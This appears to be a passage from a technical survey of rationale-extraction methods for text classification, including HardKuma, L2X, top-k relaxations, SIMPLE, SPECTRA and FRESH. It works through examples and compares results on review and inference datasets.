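The gain is large only for palate, where the policy-gradient model had the most room to improve. In a separate comparison on all aspects together, HardKuma had a lower squared error when both models kept little text, and the difference narrowed as they kept more. Using the full text gave the lowest error.

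These results favour the method as a whole and can't be credited to the HardKuma distribution alone, because the method also computed its penalties in expectation and adjusted their weight automatically. Its masks could also give words fractional values, and these words count as fully selected, so two models with equal selection rates aren't quite equally restricted.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a five-class film-review task, HardKuma reached a test accuracy of 45.84% when selecting about 40% of the text, compared with 42.22% for the policy-gradient model. Bastings and colleagues say that HardKuma matches the full-text classifier at this rate. It does on the validation data, but on the test data it was 1.6 points behind.

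SST also has sentiment labels for single words, so one can check which kinds of words the selectors drop. When each model kept about a quarter of the text, HardKuma kept 59% of the words with positive or negative sentiment and 19% of the neutral ones, compared with 56% and 21% for the policy-gradient model. Both models kept sentiment words at a much higher rate than neutral ones, and the difference was slightly larger for HardKuma.

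A third experiment used HardKuma inside an attention mechanism. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains pairs of sentences, and the model predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The baseline uses attention weights to compare every word of one sentence with every word of the other. Bastings and colleagues replaced each weight with a HardKuma value and set a target of 10% non-zero weights. In the trained model, 8.5% were non-zero, and test accuracy was 85.5%, against 86.5% for the baseline. In one example, the remaining links connect "man" with "man", "walking" with "walking" and "dog" with "cat". The zeros remove links between words, so the result shows that HardKuma can make attention sparse but does not show that it finds good rationales.

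*SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) independently compared several selectors, training each with five random seeds. Among those that sample their masks, HardKuma's prediction quality varied least across seeds. On hotel reviews, its F1 score ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for policy-gradient models that kept the top-scoring words and 0.73 to 0.92 for Gumbel-softmax models.

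Its rationales were less dependable. On the beer reviews, their overlap with the human markings averaged 0.37 but ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 across seeds, because some seeds produced a selector that kept nothing. Guerreiro and Martins also had to tune the method carefully for each dataset, including the Lagrangian settings. Later results for HardKuma with BERT were weaker.

### What a partly selected word means

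If the classifier receives "ruby" at 57% strength, the effect on the prediction depends on the classifier and could be anywhere from no effect to a decisive one. As with soft masks, the classifier can learn to scale the word back up, and may respond to it almost as strongly as at full strength. Showing the word in a paler colour would therefore wrongly suggest that it was 57% selected or had contributed 57% of its evidence.

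A safe way to show the selection to users is to fully highlight every word with a non-zero mask entry. The guarantee about the remaining words then holds without qualification, because their mask entries are exactly 0. Bastings and colleagues also count selected words this way in their results.

Such a display does not show the strengths, which the selector computes from the whole text. For example, the selector could use a word like "delicious" to recognise a favourable review, then pass on "beer" at strength 0.9 in favourable reviews and 0.3 in bad ones. The user would see the same highlighted word in both, while the classifier could predict the rating from its strength. A mask of zeros and ones leaves less room to encode the label this way. To test for such encoding, one can set every non-zero entry to 1 and run the classifier again. If accuracy hardly changes, the classifier relied little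 on the strengths. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the classifier may just not have been trained with those words at full strength.

At test time the model no longer draws masks at random. For each word, Bastings and colleagues compare the probabilities of exactly 0, exactly 1 and a fraction, and take the likeliest of the three. If this is a fraction, they use the mean of the Kumaraswamy distribution before stretching,

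$$\mathbb{E}[k]=b\,\mathrm{B}\!\left(1+\tfrac1a,\;b\right),$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. For $a=b=0.5$ the fraction is likeliest and the mean is 0.533. The value of 0.575 was a single training draw and wouldn't appear in the finished model.

This rule can make the selection rate at test time differ from the rate in training. With $a=0.05$ and $b=0.25$, a word has a non-zero entry on 58% of training draws, but the finished model drops it because 0 is the likeliest of the three outcomes. With $a=b=1$, the word adds 0.92 to the expected length, and the finished model keeps it. Builders should therefore measure the selection rate on test-time masks rather than rely on the expected length controlled during training.

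How often values between 0 and 1 remain after training depends on the task. In the seven SNLI examples that Bastings and colleagues print, 26 of the 29 non-zero attention weights are below 1. Attention weights are naturally graded, so mask values for words may well be closer to 0 or 1, and anyone building a selector can easily check by counting the fractions.

HardKuma's fractional values can be rounded to 0 or 1 after training. *LycheeDecode* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses HardKuma to decide which attention heads of a language model search the whole context and which reuse a short list of tokens found by other heads. A Lagrangian scheme limits the number of searching heads, and after training a head searches only if its mean HardKuma value exceeds 0.5. In a rationale model, the same rule would give the user a plain list of selected words, but it would also bring back a mismatch between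 training and use. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma performed well with its original test-time rule, but not when they kept a fixed number of top-scoring words or a single span.

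## Selecting a fixed number of words or connected phrases

A selector trained with a length penalty may meet its target length on average but miss it on a particular review. The methods below build the limit into the selection step, so that each finished mask keeps exactly $k$ words, or at most $k$. They still need a workaround for the gradient, because picking the top $k$ words is discontinuous, like rounding a probability to 0 or 1.

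One small example serves for all of them. A reviewer writes "ruby colour smells nice", the model has to predict the rating for look, and the selector may keep two words. It gives them these scores:

| ruby | colour | smells | nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

"Ruby" and "nice" have the two highest scores, although "nice" describes the smell. A selector that sampled each word independently, using these scores as logits, would keep exactly two words in only 31% of draws.

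### L2X: drawing one word several times

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method known as L2X. It was designed to explain a classifier that already exists, so its second network learns to reproduce that classifier's output probabilities from $k$ selected words. Later papers took over its sampling scheme to predict ratings directly. The scheme has three steps:

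1. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over all the words of the text.
2. Draw one word, $k$ times over, with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Each draw is a list of soft values that add up to 1, and at the temperature of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues use, most of the weight usually falls on one word.
3. For each word, take the largest of its $k$ values as its mask entry.

The draws are independent, so two of them can pick the same word. In the example, the word probabilities are 0.34, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.28, and both draws pick the same word 27% of the time, which leaves a one-word rationale. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme selects at most $k$ words, and they chose it because it is easy to relax.

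More training can't remove these collisions, because all the draws share one set of probabilities. A selector that draws from only ten words can at best give each a probability of one tenth, and ten draws then yield only 6.5 different words on average. After training, L2X shows the ten words with the highest scores, so the user gets a longer selection than the second network usually received in training.

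The number $k$ is also the same for every text, so a 30-word review and a 300-word review get equally long explanations. *Bounded logit attention* (2021), which presents an image method inspired by L2X, points out this restriction.

### Relaxing the choice of the top words

Collisions disappear if the selector adds Gumbel noise to each word's score once and keeps the $k$ highest. Paulus, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks*, start from this and write the choice as an optimisation problem. Among all soft masks whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $k$, find the one that maximises

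$$\sum_i u_i z_i - t\,f(z),$$

where $u_i$ is the noisy score of word $i$, $t$ the temperature and $f$ a function that favours evenly spread masks. Without $f$, the solution is simply the top $k$ words. With it, the solution changes continuously with the scores, so gradients can pass through. Ordinary Gumbel-softmax is the special case of choosing one option.

Two choices of $f$ show how different the soft masks can be. If $f$ is the negative entropy of the separate yes-or-no choices, each entry is $\sigma((u_i-\nu)/t)$. This is the soft value from the Gumbel-softmax section with one addition, an offset $\nu$ that is the same for all words and makes the entries add up to $k$. If $f$ is half the sum of the squared entries, some entries come out as exactly 0 or 1. With the noise left out and a temperature of 0.2, the example gives:

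| | ruby | colour | smells | nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Squares | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Paulus and colleagues train on soft masks and evaluate on hard ones, so the earlier cautions about leakage and about switching to hard masks also apply.

One of their variants also scores each pair of neighbouring words and adds that score to the mask's total when the mask keeps both words. They tested all the methods on the smell ratings in BeerAdvocate, with selectors of one and three convolutional layers. SoftSub in the table is an earlier relaxation of top-$k$ sampling by Xie and Ermon. Each cell gives the squared error (times 100) and the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about smell.

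| Method | 5 words, one layer | 5 words, three layers | 15 words, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 3.6 / 28.3 | 2.7 / 50.5 | 2.4 / 44.4 |
| SoftSub | 3.6 / 27.2 | 2.7 / 57.1 | 2.3 / 43.0 |
| Top $k$, four choices of $f$ | 3.5 / 25.8–29.2 | 2.6–2.7 / 59.5–62.1 | 2.2–2.3 / 44.1–44.9 |
| Top $k$ with pair scores | 2.9 / 63.1 | 2.5 / 67.9 | 2.1 / 57.7 |

The choice of $f$ made no clear difference. Pair scores helped, most of all for the one-layer selector, whose precision more than doubled. Some of that gain comes from the measure, which favours connected phrases. But the error also fell, from 3.5 to 2.9, so the phrases were more useful for prediction than scattered words.

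### Training on whole words

Two further methods give the classifier a hard mask of $k$ words during training and differ in how they estimate the selector's gradient.

*Implicit MLE* (Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi, 2021) uses the difference between two hard masks as the gradient for the selector's scores. To make the first mask, the selector adds noise to the scores and keeps the top $k$ words. Backpropagation through the classifier then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's mask value, including those of the dropped words. To make the second mask, the method shifts each score in the direction that should lower the loss and picks the top $k$ again with the same noise.

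Suppose the noise is zero, so the first mask keeps "ruby" and "nice", and the loss has a slope of −0.4 for "colour" and zero for the other words. Subtracting the slope from the scores raises "colour" from 0.7 to 1.1, so it displaces "nice" in the second mask. The update therefore raises the score of "colour", lowers that of "nice" and leaves the other two unchanged. Subtracting only 0.2 times the slope raises "colour" to just 0.78, so the two masks are identical and the gradient is zero. The size of the shift therefore needs tuning.

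Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, avoid the comparison by calculating each word's selection probability exactly. They start from an independent selector and condition on its having kept exactly $k$ words. Summing over all such masks looks hopeless, but only the count matters, so a small table is enough. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the probability that the selector keeps exactly $j$ of the first $i$ words. The last of these words is either dropped or kept, which gives

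$$a_{i,j}=a_{i-1,j}\,(1-p_i)+a_{i-1,j-1}\,p_i.$$

Filling the table takes about $nk$ steps. The sampler builds a mask by going backwards from the last word. If $j$ words are still to be chosen from the first $i$, word $i$ is kept with probability $p_i\,a_{i-1,j-1}/a_{i,j}$. The mask always selects $k$ words and follows the conditional distribution exactly.

In the example, the conditional probabilities of keeping the four words are 0.61, 0.51, 0.32 and 0.55, which add up to 2. The backward pass multiplies the classifier's slopes by the derivatives of these probabilities. With the same slope of −0.4 for "colour", the gradient is −0.100 for the score of "colour", +0.034 for "ruby", +0.029 for "smells" and +0.037 for "nice". Training raises the first score and lowers the other three, because the probabilities must add up to the fixed budget. Every word's score gets a gradient, whereas the previous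 method updated only the scores of the two words that changed places.

The gradient is still biased because, like a straight-through gradient, it relies on the slope of the loss at the sampled mask.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the bias and variance of gradient estimators on a toy problem, choosing 5 items out of 10, which is small enough to enumerate all 252 subsets and compute the true gradient. Policy gradient had no bias but high variance, SoftSub had both bias and variance, and implicit MLE had very high bias but very little variance. SIMPLE had lower variance than all of them and the lowest bias after policy gradient. The loss in this test was a sum of one term per item, whereas a text classifier's output depends on combinations of words. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) presents implicit MLE more favourably, citing lower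 variance and better results than policy gradients and task-specific relaxations in several settings. This doesn't really conflict with the toy result, because an estimator can have both low variance and high bias.

On BeerAdvocate, Ahmed and colleagues report the following, again as squared error times 100 and precision in per cent.

| Method | Look, 10 words | Palate, 10 words | Smell, 10 words | Smell, 15 words |
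|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 10.70 / 30.0 | 6.70 / 50.4 | 6.68 / 26.7 | 7.71 / 23.5 |
| SoftSub | 2.48 / 52.9 | 2.94 / 39.2 | 2.67 / 44.4 | 2.52 / 37.8 |
| Implicit MLE | 2.51 / 65.5 | 2.96 / 40.7 | 2.71 / 48.0 | 2.91 / 39.6 |
| SIMPLE | 2.35 / 66.8 | 2.68 / 44.8 | 2.23 / 47.2 | 3.20 / 53.2 |

SIMPLE has the lowest error in three of the four columns. The exception is smell with 15 words, where its error is higher than with 10 words and higher than that of SoftSub and implicit MLE. At 10 words, SIMPLE's precision is hard to distinguish from implicit MLE's, because SIMPLE's figure for look varied by 7.6 points between runs. L2X's error for smell with 10 words is more than twice what Paulus and colleagues found for the same method, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. Ahmed and colleagues also didn't test SIMPLE against the variant with pair scores, which had been the best of the relaxations.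 I expect pair scores to matter more to a rationale's quality than the choice between these gradient estimators, but nobody has shown this in a single experiment.

### SPECTRA: one best mask, without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins drop the noise altogether. In SPECTRA, the selector scores the words, and the mask is the solution of an optimisation problem with the length limit as a constraint:

$$\max_z\;\sum_i s_i z_i+r\sum_i z_i z_{i+1}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i z_i\le B.$$

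Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, $r$ a fixed bonus for keeping two neighbours, and $B$ the budget. With a budget of two and a bonus of 0.2, the six possible pairs in the example score as follows:

| Words kept | Word scores | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruby, colour | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| ruby, nice | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| colour, nice | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ruby, smells | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| smells, nice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
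| colour, smells | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Without the bonus, "ruby" and "nice" would win. The bonus tips the choice to "ruby colour", a phrase about the look of the beer.

When the number of selected words is fixed, this bonus has the same effect as the switch penalty of the 2016 model, because each adjacent pair of selected words removes two switches (ignoring the ends of the text). However, the penalty shapes the selector only during training, while the bonus is also applied whenever the trained model selects words.

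A real review has too many possible masks to list. The Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path through a sequence step by step, solves the problem if it also tracks how many words it has selected. For a 145-word review with a limit of 14 selected words, there are about 4,350 combinations of position, number of words selected and whether the last word was selected.

The best mask can change abruptly when the scores change slightly, so SPECTRA trains with a smoothed version of the selection problem. It subtracts $\tfrac{T}{2}\sum_i z_i^2$ from the objective, where $T$ is a temperature, and allows weighted combinations of masks. The resulting problem is called SparseMAP, and its solution combines only a few masks. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) extends SparseMAP to problems with several overlapping constraints, where even finding the single best structure may require an approximation,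 and derives the gradients needed to use it inside a neural network.

At a temperature of 0.2, the solution in the example combines "ruby colour" with a weight of 0.75 and "ruby nice" with a weight of 0.25, so the mask entries are 1, 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Without the bonus they would be 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.75, the same as with the squares relaxation above. Raising the score of "colour" by 0.01 raises its entry by 0.025 and lowers the entry for "nice" by the same amount.

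### When the mask contains fractions

The solution is a plain list of words, with a mask of only zeros and ones, if the best mask's score exceeds every other mask's by at least the temperature $T$ times the number of its words that the other mask leaves out. In the example, "ruby colour" scores 0.1 higher than "ruby nice" and has one word that "ruby nice" leaves out. At a temperature of 0.05 this difference is large enough, and the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0. At 0.2 it is too small, so the mask is no longer only zeros and ones.

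Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, prove that SparseMAP has a margin of this kind. They study associative memory, in which a network retrieves stored patterns that resemble a query, and the margin guarantees that the network retrieves them exactly instead of as a blend. They define one version that retrieves $k$ patterns and another that favours $k$ patterns in a row. When the patterns are the words of a text, these versions become selectors for $k$ words and for a connected phrase. They test their networks on text rationalization, among other tasks.

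When the mask contains fractions, the classifier receives "ruby" in full, "colour" at three-quarters strength and "nice" at one-quarter strength. It receives three words despite a budget of two because the budget limits the sum of the mask's entries rather than the number of non-zero entries.

Guerreiro and Martins train SPECTRA at temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 and lower the temperature to 0.001 for validation and testing. At the lower temperature, the selector almost always keeps or drops whole words, but the classifier has learned partly from words with fractional weights. Keeping the temperature low from the start would avoid this mismatch, but a mask of zeros and ones gives the selector no gradient from the prediction loss. SPECTRA would then return the same mask for a text until updates from other texts changed the scores, whereas a sampled selector may draw a different mask the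 next time.

Problems with several overlapping constraints, such as aligning the words of two sentences, can produce fractional values even at a temperature near zero, because the optimum of the relaxed problem may be fractional.

### SPECTRA against sampled selectors

Guerreiro and Martins included SPECTRA in the same five-seed comparison as HardKuma, in which all the models used small recurrent networks. The table gives the average score across seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The prediction score is F1 for hotels, where higher is better, and squared error for beer, where lower is better. Overlap is the F1 score of the selected words against human markings.

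| Selector | Hotels, F1 | Beer, error | Hotels, overlap | Beer, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, top words | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.018 (0.016–0.020) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| Gumbel-softmax, top words | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.026 (0.018–0.041) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.019 (0.016–0.020) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
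| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.017 (0.016–0.019) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

SPECTRA predicts about as well as HardKuma and varies less between seeds. Its overlap with human markings is higher on beer reviews but clearly lower on hotel reviews. HardKuma's best seed on beer reached an overlap of 0.90, which no SPECTRA run approached. SPECTRA is probably the better choice for a single training run, but HardKuma could still do better given several runs and some marked reviews for choosing among them.

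The human markings cover whole sentences, which puts models that select scattered words at a disadvantage. Requiring the Gumbel-softmax model to select one unbroken span raised its overlap on the beer data to 0.42, but also raised its squared error to 0.043. The overlap was still well below SPECTRA's 0.61.

SPECTRA is steady partly because it does not sample. Sparse attention, which is also deterministic but has no budget, scored between 0.87 and 0.92 on hotels. However, it does not control how much text is selected. On short film reviews, a version that encourages connected phrases kept between 14% and 100% of the words, depending on the seed.

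The adjacency bonus in these experiments was only 0.001 or 0.005, compared with the 0.2 used above, though its effect depends on the scale of the word scores. SPECTRA's highlights often skip function words such as "the", so they don't always form the connected phrases that the design allows. SPECTRA also took longer to train, at 600 seconds for one pass through the IMDB film reviews, compared with 120 for HardKuma or policy gradients.

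With a hard budget, the builder must choose how many words to select. In one run per budget, Guerreiro and Martins found that the F1 score on short film reviews fell from 0.80 with 20% of the words to 0.58 with 2%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, it was 0.89 with both budgets. A builder can therefore use prediction scores to detect a budget that is too small, but on long texts the scores are little help in judging how much a reader needs.

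The same optimisation layer can select links between the words of two sentences. Guerreiro and Martins trained one model to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, and another on the same data plus 30,000 examples of misleading word overlap. On test pairs where all the words overlapped but the second sentence did not follow, the first model was right 0.5% of the time and the second almost always. Yet the links they selected looked much alike. The extra training had changed how the model used the selected links, which a rationale cannot show because it contains only what was selected.

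## Alternatives to training two networks jointly

In all the methods described so far, the selector learns from the classifier's loss. Guerreiro and Martins call the sampling-based versions brittle because their results vary so much with the settings and the random seed. To avoid this problem, Jain and colleagues proposed FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency Thresholding) in 2020, which trains the networks one after another, each as an ordinary classifier. A later method by Brinner and Zarrieß uses a single network that both classifies the text and scores its words.

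### FRESH step by step

Training takes four steps:

1. Train a classifier, the support model, on the full texts and their labels.
2. Use the support model to give every word in each text an importance score.
3. Keep either the $k$ words with the highest scores or the span of $k$ neighbouring words with the highest total, and delete the rest.
4. Train a new classifier on these snippets and the original labels.

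The support model scores the words of a new text, the same rule cuts out the snippet, and the new classifier predicts the label from the snippet alone. The support model and the rule together act as the selector.

Jain and colleagues tried two ways to score words. One uses the gradient of the support model's output with respect to each word's vector. The other uses attention from the marker that BERT places at the start of every text, because BERT predicts the label from the marker's vector. A word's score is the attention weight from the marker to that word in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the attention heads. In the earlier example "ruby colour smells nice", with scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 and a budget of two, the top-$k$ rule keeps "ruby" and "nice", while the span rule keeps "ruby colour".

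No step needs a gradient through the mask. Every snippet has the intended length, and there are no penalty weights to tune. Jain and colleagues also tried setting the budget for the whole dataset instead of for each text, so that some texts could keep more than others. This made little difference for the top-$k$ rule, but for spans it lowered the F1 score by 0.02 to 0.04 on two of the datasets.

One can also train a separate network to predict which words the rule would keep, so that every word has a training target. This did not improve results on its own, but it lets one add words that people have marked to the training targets. Adding them helped slightly on one dataset and not at all on another.

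### Why the scores need not be faithful

Attention weights may misrepresent which words the support model used, but the new classifier receives only the snippet's plain text, without any of the support model's internal vectors. If the scores pick useless words, the new classifier predicts poorly, but the snippet still contains every word the classifier received, as would a snippet of random words.

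There is little evidence for choosing a scoring method by how faithfully it describes the support model. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, compared five scoring methods. On the film-review sentences of SST, the new classifier's F1 score ranged from 76.3 to 87.7 depending on the method, and methods with better sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, tended to give better classifiers (rank correlation 0.97). On grocery reviews the correlation was only 0.16, and across 18 pairings of training and test data, only four correlations were statistically significant. Correlations over five methods are rough, however. Comparing the new classifiers on development data is a more direct way to choose a method.

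### The comparison on five datasets

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a policy-gradient model and HardKuma, all using BERT or a closely related model. The budget was 10% of the text for Evidence Inference (medical trials), 30% for Movies (long film reviews), and 20% for two-class SST, AGNews (news topics) and MultiRC (questions about a passage). SST sentences average 17 words, so a 20% budget leaves three or four.

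The table gives F1 scores, with the lowest and highest of five random seeds in brackets.

| Method | SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) |
| Policy gradient, span | 0.71 (0.49–0.83) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.83 (0.80–0.92) | 0.62 (0.62–0.64) |
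| Policy gradient, top $k$ | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |
| HardKuma, span | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) | 0.77 (0.18–0.78) | 0.45 (0.40–0.49) | – | 0.41 (0.30–0.50) |
| HardKuma, top $k$ | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | – | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |
| FRESH, gradient, span | 0.70 (0.69–0.72) | 0.85 (0.84–0.85) | 0.67 (0.62–0.68) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |
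| FRESH, gradient, top $k$ | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |
| FRESH, attention, span | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.93 (0.90–0.94) | 0.63 (0.60–0.62) |
| FRESH, attention, top $k$ | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |

The best version of FRESH beats the best jointly trained model on every dataset except AGNews, where policy gradients reach 0.92 and FRESH reaches 0.91. But FRESH falls behind policy gradients on SST when it uses gradient scores, and slightly behind on MultiRC when it uses attention scores.

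On SST, the policy-gradient model's main problem is that its results vary widely between runs. Its best run, at 0.84, beat every run of FRESH, while its worst was about as good as guessing. Someone who trains the model several times and picks the best run on development data might therefore do as well with joint training as with FRESH. That would not have helped on Evidence Inference, where the best policy-gradient run reached only 0.56.

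A few of the printed figures can't be means of five runs. If one HardKuma run on AGNews scored 0.18 and none scored above 0.78, the mean is at most 0.66, but the printed figure is 0.77. That figure may be a median, which would mean that most runs did reasonably well and at least one failed completely. For FRESH with attention spans on MultiRC, the printed mean lies outside the printed range.

### Why HardKuma fell behind policy gradients

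In the 2020 comparison, HardKuma scores lower than policy gradients in seven of the eight pairs of results, all except top-$k$ selection on Evidence Inference. A year earlier, Bastings and colleagues had found that HardKuma scored higher than policy gradients on both film-review sentences and beer reviews.

Several differences in the set-up worked against HardKuma:

- **Frozen layers and zeroed words.** The recurrent networks of 2019 could learn during training how to treat the zero vectors that replace dropped words. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers of their transformers, so the lower layers could not adapt.
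- **No search for good settings.** The policy-gradient model got the best of 20 settings per dataset. HardKuma ran with the settings from its original code, because Jain and colleagues assumed that its Lagrangian scheme made a search unnecessary. The later experience of Guerreiro and Martins contradicts this.
- **Forced lengths.** Both jointly trained models tended to keep everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut their selections to the required length at test time. A classifier that had trained on nearly complete texts then had to predict from a fifth of the words.

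Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so it is unclear how much each one matters. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence that unmodified HardKuma does not work with BERT, but weak evidence that policy gradients are the better training method.

Better tuning doesn't remove the difficulty with BERT. Chrysostomou and Aletras tuned HardKuma with BERT and found it at best comparable to a version with recurrent networks, so they used the latter. The table compares this recurrent version with FRESH, whose scores are attention weights multiplied by their gradients. Each cell gives the F1 score over five runs, followed by the score of the same kind of network on the full text.

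| Dataset | FRESH / full-text BERT | HardKuma / full-text recurrent network | Share kept: FRESH / HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 87.7 / 90.1 | 77.6 / 81.7 | 20% / 57% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87.9 / 91.1 | 82.0 / 87.4 | 2% / 2% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 94.0 / 96.9 | 92.4 / 96.0 | 10% / 7% |
| Amazon, digital music | 66.1 / 70.6 | 66.8 / 67.6 | 20% / 18% |
| Amazon, groceries | 67.3 / 70.2 | 66.6 / 67.9 | 20% / 19% |
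| Amazon, musical instruments | 69.8 / 71.5 | 66.7 / 67.2 | 20% / 19% |

FRESH scores higher than HardKuma on five of the six datasets, and Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute its lead to BERT. The full-text scores support this explanation. On the three Amazon datasets, where both methods keep about the same share of the text, HardKuma scores 0.5 to 1.3 points below its own full-text network, while FRESH scores 1.7 to 4.5 points below its own. On the other three datasets, FRESH has the smaller drop. Its selections are not always better, but FRESH has the practical advantage that it can use a strong pretrained network without special care.

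### What people could do with the snippets

Jain and colleagues also replaced the classifier with people. They drew 100 test examples each from Movies and MultiRC and showed every snippet to three crowd workers. The workers guessed the label, stated their confidence and rated how easy the snippet was to read, from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of majority votes that were correct and the average readability.

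| Snippet | Movies, correct | Movies, readability | MultiRC, correct | MultiRC, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99 | 3.8 | 87 | 4.2 |
| Random span | 84 | 3.8 | 65 | 3.5 |
| Random words | 65 | 2.1 | 58 | 2.4 |
| Policy gradient, span | 88 | 4.2 | 57 | 3.6 |
| Policy gradient, top $k$ | 84 | 2.9 | 66 | 2.2 |
| FRESH, span | 92 | 3.9 | 69 | 3.7 |
| FRESH, top $k$ | 87 | 3.6 | 65 | 2.5 |

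Readers clearly found spans easier than scattered words. The evidence that FRESH picks good spans is weaker. On Movies, workers guessed correctly 84% of the time from a random span, because a span covering 30% of a review is more than 200 words long. On MultiRC, FRESH spans beat random ones by four examples out of 100, which could easily be chance. Always choosing the more common answer there would be right about 57% of the time.

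The study measures plausibility, not how the classifier reached its predictions.

### Is FRESH faithful by construction?

The title of the 2020 paper describes its method as faithful by construction. This is correct for the new classifier, but faithfulness is not guaranteed for the choice of snippet, because the support model that scores the words takes the whole text as input and was trained to predict its label.

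FRESH is therefore vulnerable to the dominant selector problem. In the beer review, the support model could predict a high rating from "delicious" while the snippet shows only the colour phrase. A jointly trained selector may or may not work out the label before it picks the words, whereas FRESH's support model is trained only to predict the label.

One advantage of FRESH is that its training doesn't encourage label encoding, because the support model isn't trained to help the new classifier. The new classifier would still learn to use any label information that the scores happened to contain. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show why it selected a particular snippet or how the classifier used it.

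FRESH also awkwardly discards its more accurate prediction. To pick three or four words from an SST sentence, it first runs a classifier that scores 0.90 on the full text, but it then uses the prediction of a second classifier that scores 0.81. This loses accuracy but makes it possible to know exactly which words the second classifier received.

### One network for classifying and scoring

Brinner and Zarrieß keep the full-text prediction and train the network to mark the words it is based on. They start from a 2019 design by Yu and colleagues, which has three networks: a selector, a classifier that reads the selected words, and a complement classifier that reads the rest. The selector learns to choose words that help the classifier and to leave nothing useful for the complement classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß use one transformer for all three roles and call it a rationalized transformer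 predictor. They call the procedure self-training because it uses the network's own predictions to evaluate its masks.

For a text $x$ with true class $c$, a training step works as follows:

1. The network reads the unaltered text and outputs class probabilities, along with a separate mask $m$ for each class, with values between 0 and 1.
2. The mask for $c$ produces two altered texts. In one, words with low mask values fade towards $b$, the vector of an uninformative padding token. In the other, words with high values fade:

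$$x^{\text{keep}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,b,\qquad x^{\text{rest}}=(1-m)\,x+m\,b.$$

3. The same network classifies both altered texts.
4. The loss, apart from the weights of its terms and the penalties on the mask, is

$$\text{CE}\big(M(x),y\big)+\text{CE}\big(M(x^{\text{keep}}),y\big)+\max\big(0,\;M_c(x^{\text{rest}})-\alpha\big),$$

where $M$ is the network's output, $M_c$ the probability it gives to class $c$, CE the cross-entropy and $\alpha$ a small threshold.

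Blending replaces sampling, so every operation from the mask to the loss is differentiable and backpropagation gives each mask value a gradient. The network's parameters are treated as constants when it classifies the altered texts, so those two loss terms can change the masks that the first pass produces but don't train the network to classify altered texts. The classifier learns from complete texts from the start, which avoids the problem in joint training where each network needs the other to be trained first.

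The separate masks help with texts that belong to several classes. If a scientific abstract addresses two hypotheses, each hypothesis gets its own highlighted passage.

To get connected phrases, the network outputs a strength and a width for each word, and each word's strength also raises or lowers the mask values of its neighbours. At a width of 3, which the training favours, an adjacent word receives 72% of the strength, a word two places away 26% and a word three places away 5%. Brinner and Zarrieß found that strengthening the usual switch penalty soon led to masks that kept every word or none.

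### Results of self-training

They tested the method on long film reviews and on invasion biology abstracts that each address one or more of ten hypotheses. The table compares it with their own versions of the two-network and three-network designs and with Shapley value sampling, which explains an ordinary classifier by removing words in random orders and measuring how the prediction changes. Each cell gives the figure for film reviews, then the one for abstracts.

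| Method | F1 for labels | Overlap with human markings | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 0.930 / 0.753 | 0.508 / 0.270 | −0.024 / −0.052 | 0.210 / 0.367 |
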